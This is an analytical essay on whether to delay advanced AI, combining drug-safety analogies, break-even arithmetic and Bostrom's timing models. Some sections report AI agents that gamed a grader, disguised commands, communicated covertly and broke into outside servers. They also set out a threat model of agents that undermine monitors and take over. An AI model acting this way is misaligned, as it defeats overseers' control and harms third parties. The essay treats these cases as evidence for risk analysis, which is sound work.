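Estimates of harm from drugs, unlike those of the risk from advanced AI, are based on observed cases. Doctors know roughly how often the antibiotic chloramphenicol killed people because they could count the deaths and the patients. Counts can still lead to different estimates, as they did for Vioxx, but researchers could improve on the first count by comparing patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. A larger survey would measure experts' beliefs more precisely, but wouldn't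 necessarily make those beliefs more accurate.

To judge a delay, we also need to know how fast the risk falls, but almost all these figures describe only how high it is. McAleese offers one of the few explicit guesses, that each year of alignment work lowers the risk by about one percentage point. He assumes steady progress on a problem that takes about 50 years to solve. He calls the guess very uncertain, and it predates the models that Amodei thinks have made safety research much more productive.

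### Letting tests decide when to launch

Since nobody knows the level of risk, part of the value of waiting is the chance to find out. Bostrom has built a model of this, one of several about when to launch superintelligence. It starts when an AGI system exists but nobody has released it:

1. The chance that releasing the system would cause a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The decision-maker does not know which, and treats all seven as equally likely.
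2. Safety work lowers the risk over time. Progress is fastest in the first weeks or months, when researchers can at last examine the real system, and then slows down.
3. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20% of its level at the previous test, researchers run a new test. A system with a risk of 30% at that moment has a 30% chance of failing.
4. The decision-maker uses the result to revise the probabilities of the seven levels, by the same Bayesian reasoning that the FDA's draft guidance describes for drug trials.
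5. At every point the decision-maker can launch or keep waiting, and chooses whichever gives people now alive the better prospects, counting both the length and the quality of their lives.

We can work out the first two tests by hand. The seven levels average 50%, and safety work lowers this to 40% by the first test and 32% by the second. The next table shows how the test results change the estimate.

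| | Estimated risk without tests | If every test so far was a pass | If every test so far was a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | – | – |
| After the first test | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| After the second test | 32% | 13% | 56% |

After one failure the risk estimate is higher than at the start, even though the system has become safer, because the failure suggests the system was one of the dangerous ones all along. The estimate is 13% after two passes and 56% after two failures. It would be odd to launch at the same time in both cases, even though the amount of safety work is the same.

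So the best plan is to launch sooner if the system passes its tests and later if it fails them, instead of fixing a date in advance. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, this rule leads to a short delay on average, and typically to a launch within a year or two unless the system was very risky to begin with. Testing improves people's prospects compared with the best fixed pause, sometimes because they wait less and sometimes because the launch is safer. The improvements are small in percentage terms, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather crude tests, which can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

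The model relies heavily on the assumption that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to its danger. But a capable system might behave well only while researchers are watching. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the program that graded them. The model also treats tests as independent, but real tests may miss the same problems, in which case passing a second test adds little evidence of safety.

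People also have to be honest about the results. Suppose half of all failures get reported as passes, because the system cheats or the developer explains the failure away. After one reported pass, the risk is really 34%, but anyone who trusts the report will put it at 24%. Bostrom himself says testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on what they learn. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that outside evaluators with desks at an AI company would stay independent, because they would either depend on its money or earn so much less than its staff that they would end up applying for jobs there. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that, even with honest evaluators, contested judgment calls about blocking a model are unavoidable.

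### How a delay can add risk

McAleese distinguishes state risks, which build up as long as the world remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single event. Nuclear war is a state risk, and the arrival of superintelligence is a step risk. A delay may make the step safer, but it also prolongs exposure to the state risks that a safe superintelligence could remove.

Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes hardly affect the result, because their risk is about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. Man-made dangers are more serious, and Carlsmith uses a round figure of 0.1 points a year for all existential catastrophes other than those from AI. If a year of alignment work removes one point of AI risk, as McAleese guesses, a year's delay still lowers the total risk by at least 0.9 points. The delay would raise the total risk if the work removed less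 than 0.1 points, or if the other dangers grew enough. Those dangers may well be growing. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI is making biological catastrophe more likely by giving more people the necessary skills, and a pause on new models would leave the existing ones in use.

A pause can also create risks for later. Bostrom warns of an "overhang", in which chips and algorithms keep improving while developers hold back from using them. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year pause on large training runs, developers would afterwards get eight times as much out of the same chips. AI could then advance suddenly, with no chance for people to learn from the models in between. Eightfold is probably too high, since algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had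 less computing power for experiments, but even a smaller jump could undo some of the safety gained.

Several of the other dangers on Bostrom's list are political. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Badly written rules can produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work and slows useful applications. A government might exempt its own military, so that development continues with less openness and more emphasis on weapons. Any system strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause would also be a dangerous concentration of power, one of Carlsmith's main worries. These are mostly objections to a badly designed pause, but they still matter because the people who call for a pause seldom get to design it.

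Rivalry between states makes the effect of a delay harder to estimate. At the eight-month rate, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up a little over two years after the leader stopped. If that country was also less careful, the pause would have made catastrophe more likely. Even so, whether a country has a reason to race depends on what its rival does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race, but if it is going slowly, rushing ahead would add 40 percentage points of risk. Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause first, to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race.

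Bostrom finds fewer of these problems when a leading company uses some of its lead to do extra safety work just before launch. This kind of pause requires no enforcement system, ends by itself when a competitor catches up, and gives researchers a finished system to test. But a lead of a few months allows only a few months of safety work, which may not be enough if the first tests go badly.

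## Comparing yearly deaths with a catastrophe that can happen only once

Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cause 3 million deaths and lower the chance of human extinction by half a percentage point. We can't directly compare a number of deaths with a change in probability, but we can multiply the change in probability by the world population to get the expected number of deaths avoided.

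### The break-even rule

Let L be the number of deaths that a delay causes, N the number of people in the world, and r the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of extinction. Extinction would kill N people, so lowering its probability by r saves r × N lives on average. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

r × N > L, or in other words r > L/N

A year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by L/N, where L is the number of deaths AI would have prevented that year and N is the world population. About 62 million people die each year, and the world population is about 8.2 billion. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or 0.76 percentage points, to break even. If AI would have prevented 5% of them, the break-even reduction is 0.04 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,600.

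| Effective delay | Break-even if AI would prevent 5% of deaths | If 50% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.0003 points | 0.003 points | 0.006 points |
| 1 year | 0.04 points | 0.38 points | 0.76 points |
| 12 years | 0.45 points | 4.5 points | 9.1 points |

These thresholds are low compared with most estimates of the danger. If a year of alignment work removes one percentage point of risk, as McAleese guesses, a year's delay would be justified in every column. If it removes only 0.1 points, the delay would be justified only in the 5% column. The value of r must be the reduction in risk from the extra work minus any risk the delay adds.

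The rule is approximate, and several corrections change the threshold. AI prevents deaths only if it doesn't cause the catastrophe, so waiting loses fewer lives when the risk is high. If the chance of extinction is 50%, the threshold falls by half, to 0.38 points for a year in which AI might have prevented every death. But a superintelligence that escaped human control might not kill everyone, so Bostrom suggests using the expected fraction of people killed instead of the chance of extinction. If the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, the original threshold doubles to 1.5 points.

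The rule also counts all lives equally, though most people who die waiting for a cure are old, and extinction would kill children too. If those who die waiting lose 10 years each and those killed by extinction lose 40, Bostrom's round figure for the average person alive today, then counting life-years cuts the threshold to a quarter, or 0.19 points. But if AI would extend everybody's life by centuries, an 80-year-old who just misses the cure loses about as much as a child does, and the threshold returns to roughly 0.76. Finally, the rule leaves out people not yet born, and counting them would lower the threshold enormously.

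### What changes when there is only one chance

One might object that averages make no sense here, because extinction will either happen or not. If a delay lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 19%, then 99 times out of 100 the delay doesn't affect whether humanity survives, and the people who died waiting got nothing in return.

A catastrophe that can happen only once can still be compared with yearly deaths. Bostrom's heart patient will have the operation at most once, and should still care whether it kills 2% or 40% of patients. Someone who refused to use probabilities for single events would have no reason to prefer the safer surgeon. People who dislike large gambles will usually want to give extra weight to avoiding extinction, because it is by far the worst outcome.

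The heart patient does have one big advantage, because the surgeon has operated on other people. Weighing drug harms works because regulators make many separate decisions, the losses are limited, there are records of how often things go wrong, someone can withdraw the product, and regulators learn from each mistake. Advanced AI meets these conditions much less well.

Regulators can rely on averages because one drug's failure leaves the benefits of the others intact. AI companies also release many models, but if any one of them causes extinction, the benefits of the others are lost as well. If each of ten releases carries a 0.5% chance of extinction, the chance that at least one of them causes it is

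1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9%

There are also no past frequencies from which to estimate the risk from superintelligence, and a single success would provide very little evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% and another puts it at 40%. If superintelligence arrives and all goes well, the first will have thought that outcome 99% likely and the second 60%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by only about 5 to 3. The second could still reasonably say that humanity was lucky. With a drug, a trial on a few hundred patients would settle a disagreement this large.

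Even Vioxx left nearly everybody unharmed, but a catastrophe with AI could kill the whole population.

A company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers by switching it off, which is easier than getting a drug out of every medicine cabinet. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or one that has copied itself onto other machines.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

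Many people see a reason to wait in the fact that a delay can be ended but extinction can't be undone. Economists have worked out when this kind of asymmetry is a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development projects. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the idea in a two-period model with simple algebra.

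Imagine a dam that would earn $10 million in its first decade. After that, there is an 80% chance that it brings another $50 million, and a 20% chance that the flooded valley turns out to have been so valuable that the dam does $100 million of net harm. The planners have three options:

- Build now: 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = $30 million on average.
- Wait ten years, learn nothing and then build: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = $20 million.
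- Wait ten years, learn what the valley is worth, and build only if the dam would do good: 0.8 × 50 = $40 million.

Planners who ignore the possibility that they might learn the answer will build now, because they value building at $30 million and waiting at $20 million. If they expect to learn the answer, they should wait, because waiting is then worth $40 million. The $20 million that learning adds to the value of waiting is the quasi-option value.

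This is not always a sufficient reason to wait. If the chance of the bad outcome were 5% instead of 20%, building now would be worth $52.5 million and waiting to learn $47.5 million, so the planners should build even though they can never get the valley back. Fisher and Hanemann quote the 1974 paper's similar conclusion that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which one then weighs against the costs as usual. In its account of quasi-option value, the OECD stresses that uncertainty and irreversibility don't give a delay option value unless there is also a chance to learn more.

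In the example, waiting to learn is better whenever the expected loss it avoids (0.2 × 100 = 20) is larger than the first decade's earnings (10). For AI, the expected loss avoided is r × N and the forgone earnings are L, so the same comparison gives the break-even rule. The rule therefore already includes option value, as long as r counts the catastrophes that people avoid by discovering that a system is dangerous and refusing to launch it. Estimating r this way and then demanding an extra margin because extinction is irreversible would count option value twice. Similarly, Fisher and Hanemann don't treat quasi-option value as a separate benefit once the analyst has properly allowed for learning.

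Advocates of speed can fairly reply to the argument from irreversibility that every death caused by delay is final too. Someone who dies in 2029 gains nothing from a cure in 2030. This is a reason to count those deaths in full, and L includes them, just as the example includes the $10 million that the planners never get back. But the survivors of a year's delay can still decide to launch, while extinction would leave nobody to make any later decision.

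A second reply is that the delay might not end. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". He compares it to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. At each planned launch date, the danger is immediate and the benefits are some way off, so people decide to wait a little longer. The delay could also keep being extended without any weakness of will if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since they have less to lose by waiting. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

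Even a small chance that a pause becomes a long ban matters. Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths, and a one-year pause has a 5% chance of turning into a fifty-year ban. The expected number of deaths from the delay then rises from 31 million to about 107 million, and the reduction in extinction risk needed to offset them rises from 0.38 to 1.3 percentage points. But the ban would also hold off the catastrophe for fifty years. If the risk of extinction is 20%, that would save about 1.6 billion lives in expectation, roughly as many as the ban would lose. The fear of a permanent ban should therefore matter a lot to people who put the risk well below 20%, and fairly little to people who put it well above.

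How easily a delay can be reversed also depends on the type of delay. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that waiting can mean missing an opportunity altogether. A company can end its own six-week postponement at any time, but a treaty with inspectors and no end date would be much harder to undo.

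The result about waiting assumes that planners can learn without building, as a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if building is the only way to learn, the case for some building gets stronger. An oil company, for example, has to drill an exploratory well to find out whether there is oil.

AI looks more like the oil, because researchers learn most about a dangerous system once it exists. Fisher and Hanemann then ask how much building is needed to get the information. One well may be enough, and researchers may likewise need only a finished model in a laboratory, without a public release. This is a stronger argument for holding back finished systems than for stopping research. However, it assumes that the laboratory can contain the model, and OpenAI's laboratory failed to contain one in July 2026.

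### Fat tails

Nobody can say how likely an AI catastrophe is to within a factor of ten. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this kind of ignorance can overwhelm an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. His central idea is the fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme outcomes get less likely only slowly as they get worse. The number of deaths in a war has a fat tail because the worst wars are many times deadlier than a typical one, whereas adult height has a thin tail because nobody is twice the average height.

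Weitzman shows that ignorance alone can give a probability distribution a fat tail. We learn a lot from experience about ordinary outcomes but little about extreme ones, because they are rare. A careful forecaster therefore has to allow that extremes may be much more common than they appear from the data.

The second ingredient is that the harm grows faster as people get poorer. Losing half your income is bad, but losing half of what remains is worse, since you may starve. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) simplifies the mathematics to show how the two ingredients interact. The next table uses his example values to show what happens as we consider deeper collapses, each leaving people with a tenth as much to live on as the one before.

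| | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinner tail, milder aversion to risk | Falls 316-fold | Rises 32-fold | Falls tenfold |
| Fatter tail, stronger aversion to risk | Falls 100-fold | Rises 316-fold | Rises threefold |

The expected harm is finite in the first case, because deeper collapses add less and less to it, and infinite in the second, because they add more and more. Weitzman calls this second result the dismal theorem. A society that took it literally would pay almost anything to make a collapse slightly less likely. Weitzman asks whether the theorem would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and says he doesn't know the full answer.

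Nordhaus replies that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. The tail must be very fat, and the harm must have no upper limit. He imagines that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. With unlimited harm, we ought to spend the money whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or far smaller still, which is absurd. He suggests treating the end of civilisation as extremely bad but finitely bad, just as governments put a finite value on preventing a single death. He also looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. (None of those countries had been through anything like human extinction, so this is weak evidence about the far end of the tail.)

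Corey Dethier observes that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count when governments make decisions.

Nordhaus is right about the infinity in the case of the break-even rule. The rule counts only people alive now, so the loss can't exceed 8.2 billion lives. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include any policy. Even if the expected harm from asteroids were infinite, that wouldn't help us decide what to do if no available policy could stop the worst ones. In the same way, a high risk of extinction justifies a delay only if the delay would lower that risk.

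Weitzman's weaker claim still applies, though. He gives two grounds for worrying less about a possible catastrophe. One is good data, such as astronomers' records of asteroid orbits and past collisions. The other is a general reason to think disaster is unlikely, such as his argument that genetically modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes. Advanced AI has neither comparable data nor an accepted argument of that kind. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his 2009 list of nightmare scenarios but judged them far less critical than climate change, while admitting that this judgment might be little more than raw intuition.

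### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

If the probabilities are so uncertain, perhaps we should decide without them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses how in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He thinks regulators should pay special attention to catastrophic risks even when they are unlikely. When nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He attaches conditions, because a precaution can be very expensive or create serious dangers of its own. Without these conditions, a rule against taking risks would forbid those precautions too.

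Comparing worst outcomes doesn't settle whether to delay AI, because launching it and delaying it could both end in extinction. The comparison would favour delay if the worst outcome of waiting were tens of millions of deaths a year. But during a delay, terrorists might release an engineered disease that a safe superintelligence would have stopped, or a less careful country might take the lead. We therefore have to ask which option is more likely to lead to extinction, and that requires the probabilities we were trying to avoid by comparing only worst outcomes.

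Tiny or invented probabilities affect the three approaches differently. Suppose someone makes up a scenario in which launching a new AI model has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world. Under the break-even rule, removing that risk is worth about eight lives, which can't justify a delay that causes thousands of deaths. Under the dismal theorem, taken literally, removing it could be worth more than the whole economy. Sunstein's approach gives the scenario full weight once regulators accept that the outcome is possible and its probability unknown, so they need some other way to decide which scenarios are credible.

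The break-even rule keeps tiny probabilities from justifying a delay, but it doesn't prevent people from inventing larger ones. A risk reduction of 1% is as easy to make up as one in a billion, and it would justify a year's delay in every column of the break-even table. People can also make up the share of deaths that AI would prevent.

A partial remedy is to work out what someone must believe to reach a given verdict. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and would prevent 5% of deaths. To oppose a year's delay on this count, they must believe that a year of safety work would remove less than 1% of the danger, because the threshold of 0.04 percentage points is less than a hundredth of the 5% risk. If they think AI would prevent all deaths, they need only believe that the year would remove less than about 15% of the danger. This second belief is quite reasonable,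 but the first is hard to defend unless the delay is badly designed or adds dangers of its own.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

AI has already failed in ways that people survived, but so far we have assumed that the danger from AI is one-shot, with no earlier failures that people survive and learn from.

The best example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May, agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store and found a way through it to the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 4 July their activity crashed the store. Staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, but the people in charge restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.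 Over the next few days they used exposed login details and previously unknown software flaws to take over servers at Hugging Face. By the time a security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, the agents had also taken control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives a personal account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had formed teams, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They were trying to solve hacking exercises and had already found a way to cheat. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring program worked, so that it wouldn't catch them. According to OpenAI, the scoring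 program it used didn't make the check they were trying to evade, so the attack gained them nothing.

The damage was small compared with drug disasters. Nobody was hurt, although the agents obtained some private data. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the computing cost of the investigation at $4–15 million.

OpenAI also learned that its monitors of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched them on for these tests. The model's tendency to attack computer systems in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI now requires the monitors for all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless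 they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Drug safety improves in much the same way, missed warnings included. An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Warnings about the asthma drug isoproterenol were missed in much the same way. A survivable failure makes the next one less likely only if someone notices it and changes something.

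### Whether the worst failure would come with a warning

Cotra is more pessimistic, arguing that the investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents made little effort to hide it from people. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised commands as other commands, but they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. They could have used similar tricks against human reviewers.

Cotra describes how a later group of agents might do this. The agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps building more capable models, which the hidden agents recruit, and gives them more and more of its work. Governments and armies come to depend on the same models. By the time anyone sees clearly what has happened, it is too late to reverse it. Cotra wrote in August 2026 that agents would probably be capable of the first step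 within six months, and doubted that there would be another warning as clear as this one before it was too late.

The argument doesn't show that the worst failure will come without warning. Each step gives people a chance to notice something, and agents that are new to deceiving humans will probably make mistakes. The disguised commands that the investigators found were small tests and fairly obvious, but Cotra says it is hard to rule out subtler ones. People would see fewer failures whether agents became safer or got better at hiding.

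Bigger warnings may also come between this incident and a final catastrophe. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity would survive that and could hardly overlook it.

How much a warning helps depends on how likely it is and how people respond. Suppose the chance of a final catastrophe is 10% without any further warning, and a serious warning would lead companies to cut it in half. The overall risk is then 6% if there is an 80% chance that such a warning comes first, and 9% if there is only a 20% chance. AI developers may therefore be able to learn from mistakes before a final catastrophe, but even in the more hopeful case here, that possibility removes only 40% of the risk.

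### Which AI harms resemble drug harms

Some AI harms therefore fit the drug model well, and others hardly fit it at all.

| Harm | Who or what is at stake | Can people stop it once it starts? | Past cases to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screening tool misses cancers | The tool's patients | Yes, by switching the tool off | Many, including large trials |
| Agents break into computer systems | So far mostly data and money | So far yes, after days or weeks | A few incidents |
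| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | Possibly many millions of people | Only partly, because the disease may keep spreading | Natural pandemics |
| Humans permanently lose control of AI | Possibly everyone | No | None |

For the first two kinds of harm, a regulator can test the product, monitor it after release and withdraw it if necessary, much as the FDA does. Delaying all advanced AI would sacrifice a lot to prevent them. Under the break-even rule, even a biological attack is a weak reason for a general delay, unless it could threaten humanity as a whole. Suppose an engineered disease would kill 50 million people, and AI would prevent 5% of yearly deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 3.1 million more deaths. To break even, the delay would have to lower the chance of the attack by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 0.04 points for extinction. Restricting the biological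 information people can get from a model could prevent the same attack while delaying far fewer cures.

The case for delaying advanced AI as a whole therefore depends mainly on the last row, where the smallest reduction in risk would justify a delay but the evidence is weakest. The Hugging Face incident belongs in the second row if we judge it by the damage it did. But similar behaviour by more capable agents could lead to the outcome in the last row, so the incident is also some of the best available evidence about that danger.

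## Choosing how long to wait

A delay that is worthwhile in its first year may be wasteful by its tenth. If safety researchers make their biggest gains early, each further year removes less risk than the one before, while people keep dying at about the same rate. One can choose a launch date by applying the break-even rule each year and launching superintelligence once another year of waiting would lose more lives than it saves.

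Bostrom's models of how long to wait grow out of his comparison with heart surgery. Without the operation, his patient can expect to live several more months. She might put it off if a more skilful surgeon were about to arrive. The right date also depends on how much she dislikes risk and how much better she would feel afterwards. The models represent each of these factors as a number.

### Launching now or never

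The simplest model offers only two options, launching at once or never launching. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, the average person alive today has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance x of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

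(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on how much extra life AI would provide. If people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to 67%.

At a 97% risk, launching now and never launching are equally good for somebody who cares only about how many years they can expect to live. That doesn't mean anyone should accept a 97% risk, or even a 30% one, if a few years of work would make the launch much safer.

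### When another year stops being worthwhile

The next model allows for that work. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch, m1 the rate after a successful launch, p the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and λ the rate at which safety work reduces p. A launch today gives each person (1 − p)/m1 more years on average. Waiting for a short time dt changes this in three ways:

1. Everyone lives through the wait, which is worth dt years.
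2. A fraction m0 × dt of people die during the wait, and each of them loses the (1 − p)/m1 years that a launch would have given them.
3. The risk falls by λ × p × dt, which is worth λ × p × dt/m1 years to each person.

Adding these up and multiplying by m1, we find that waiting is worthwhile as long as

λp + m1 > m0(1 − p)

On the left is the risk removed per year, plus a very small term for the time that people spend alive while waiting. On the right are the people who die in a year of waiting and would have survived the launch. This is the break-even rule, with the correction for people whom the launch would have killed anyway. Solving for p, one should wait until the risk has fallen to

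p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + λ)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously by 20% a year, so λ = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223. With Bostrom's values of m0 = 1/40 = 0.025 and m1 = 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007, p* = 0.0243/0.248 ≈ 9.8%. The risk reaches that level after ln(0.5/0.098)/0.223 ≈ 7.3 years.

We can check this with rough arithmetic. Waiting the first year cuts the risk from 50% to 40%. In that year 2.5% of people die, but launching would have killed half of them anyway, so waiting adds 10 percentage points to the average chance of survival and subtracts 1.25. After seven years, another year would cut the risk from 10.5% to 8.4%, which adds 2.1 points and subtracts 2.2, so launching is better than waiting. Someone who repeats the calculation after three years will arrive at the same date, because the risk has fallen in the meantime.

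The formula is the one in Bostrom's appendix, and it reproduces his table of waiting times. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year. (One entry is a misprint, as a reader who rebuilt the model pointed out. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

Launching early is best when progress on safety is either very fast or very slow. If researchers can remove 99% of the risk in a year, nobody needs to wait much longer than that. If they can remove only 1% of it a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is better to launch at once, even at a risk of 50%. The longest waits are best when progress is moderate or the starting risk is extremely high.

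The figure of 1,400 years, which some readers have called arbitrary, matters for the choice between launching now and never launching, but it hardly affects the best launch date. If people could live for a million years after a successful launch, the best wait in the example would fall only from 7.3 to 7.2 years. A longer life after launch means people have more to lose by dying before it, but also more to lose if it goes wrong, and the two effects nearly cancel. The best wait changes more when the benefit is small. If AI raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best wait would be about 12 years.

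The rule also shows where the surgery comparison is misleading. A patient with six months to live has a death rate of about 2 a year, eighty times the rate Bostrom assumes for humanity. If surgeons cut the risk of the operation by 20% a year, and success would give her 20 more years, she should have it immediately at any risk below 88%, while humanity in the example should wait until the risk is below 10%. Most people are more like a healthy 40-year-old with a condition that will probably kill them at 80. That person has good reason to want the operation eventually, but not right away.

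### The death rate in the model

Even the figure of 2.5% a year is too high for a delay of a few years. It comes from dividing 1 by the 40 years the average person has left, which would be right if people died at the same rate at every age. But most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, or 62 million people. A rate of 2.5% would mean 205 million deaths a year.

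Bostrom doesn't publish waiting times for the actual death rate, but we can calculate them with his formula. With m0 = 0.0076, p* in the example falls from 9.8% to 3.0%, and the best wait rises from 7.3 to 12.7 years. The last column of the next table uses the same death rate for other cases.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.76% die each year |
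|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 20% | None | 2.3 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 20% | 7.3 years | 12.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The change matters most where the original model gives a short wait because progress is slow. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to eleven years.

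The last column somewhat overstates the waits. Bostrom counts only people alive today, whose death rate will rise as they age, with no newborns to lower the average. The formula uses the death rate at launch. If that had risen to 1%, the best wait would be about 11 years in the example and about 9 years in the case that started at eight months, so the correction would be smaller but still large.

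(The actual death rate can't replace Bostrom's in the choice between now and never. If 0.76% of people died each year for ever, the average person would have 132 years left. That choice depends on the whole length of people's lives, for which 40 years is a reasonable figure.)

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The model so far counts a year of life in the year 3000 the same as one next year. Bostrom relaxes this and two other assumptions in turn. The next table shows the results when the risk falls by 10% a year, with the 2.5% death rate he uses. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

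| Model | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years count for 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting, or valuing each later year slightly less than the one before, lengthens the wait because most of the benefit lies centuries away, while the danger is immediate. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97% to 1 − 18/33, or about 44%. Many philosophers would say that people shouldn't discount future years of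 life, but plenty of people do.

A better life after launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. Once that life is very attractive, making it a thousand times better barely changes the best launch date, because people mainly want to be sure of reaching it. A better life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is equally good before and after launch. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life soon.

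The last row allows for risk aversion. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He represents this by giving each extra year less value the more years a person already has. If x is the amount of life, discounted and adjusted for quality, its value is proportional to x^0.74. He takes the exponent from studies in health economics, where estimates usually lie between 0.65 and 0.85.

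This is rather mild. Someone with an exponent of 0.74 would refuse the coin flip for a doubled life but accept it for one 2.6 times as long, since 2.6^0.74 ≈ 2. In the model with discounting and a better life after launch, that person would launch now rather than never at any risk below about 61%. Someone who would flip the coin only for a life ten times as long would have an exponent of 0.3 and a threshold of about 32%. The health studies are a reasonable source, but ordinary choices about health are very different from a gamble on living for centuries.

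### Reaching AGI quickly and pausing afterwards

Safety work probably won't advance at a steady rate. As in his testing model, Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have a real AGI system to examine, followed by a slowdown. He calls the burst a "safety windfall", and expects AGI itself to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now, and the risk falls as follows:

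| Stage after AGI exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

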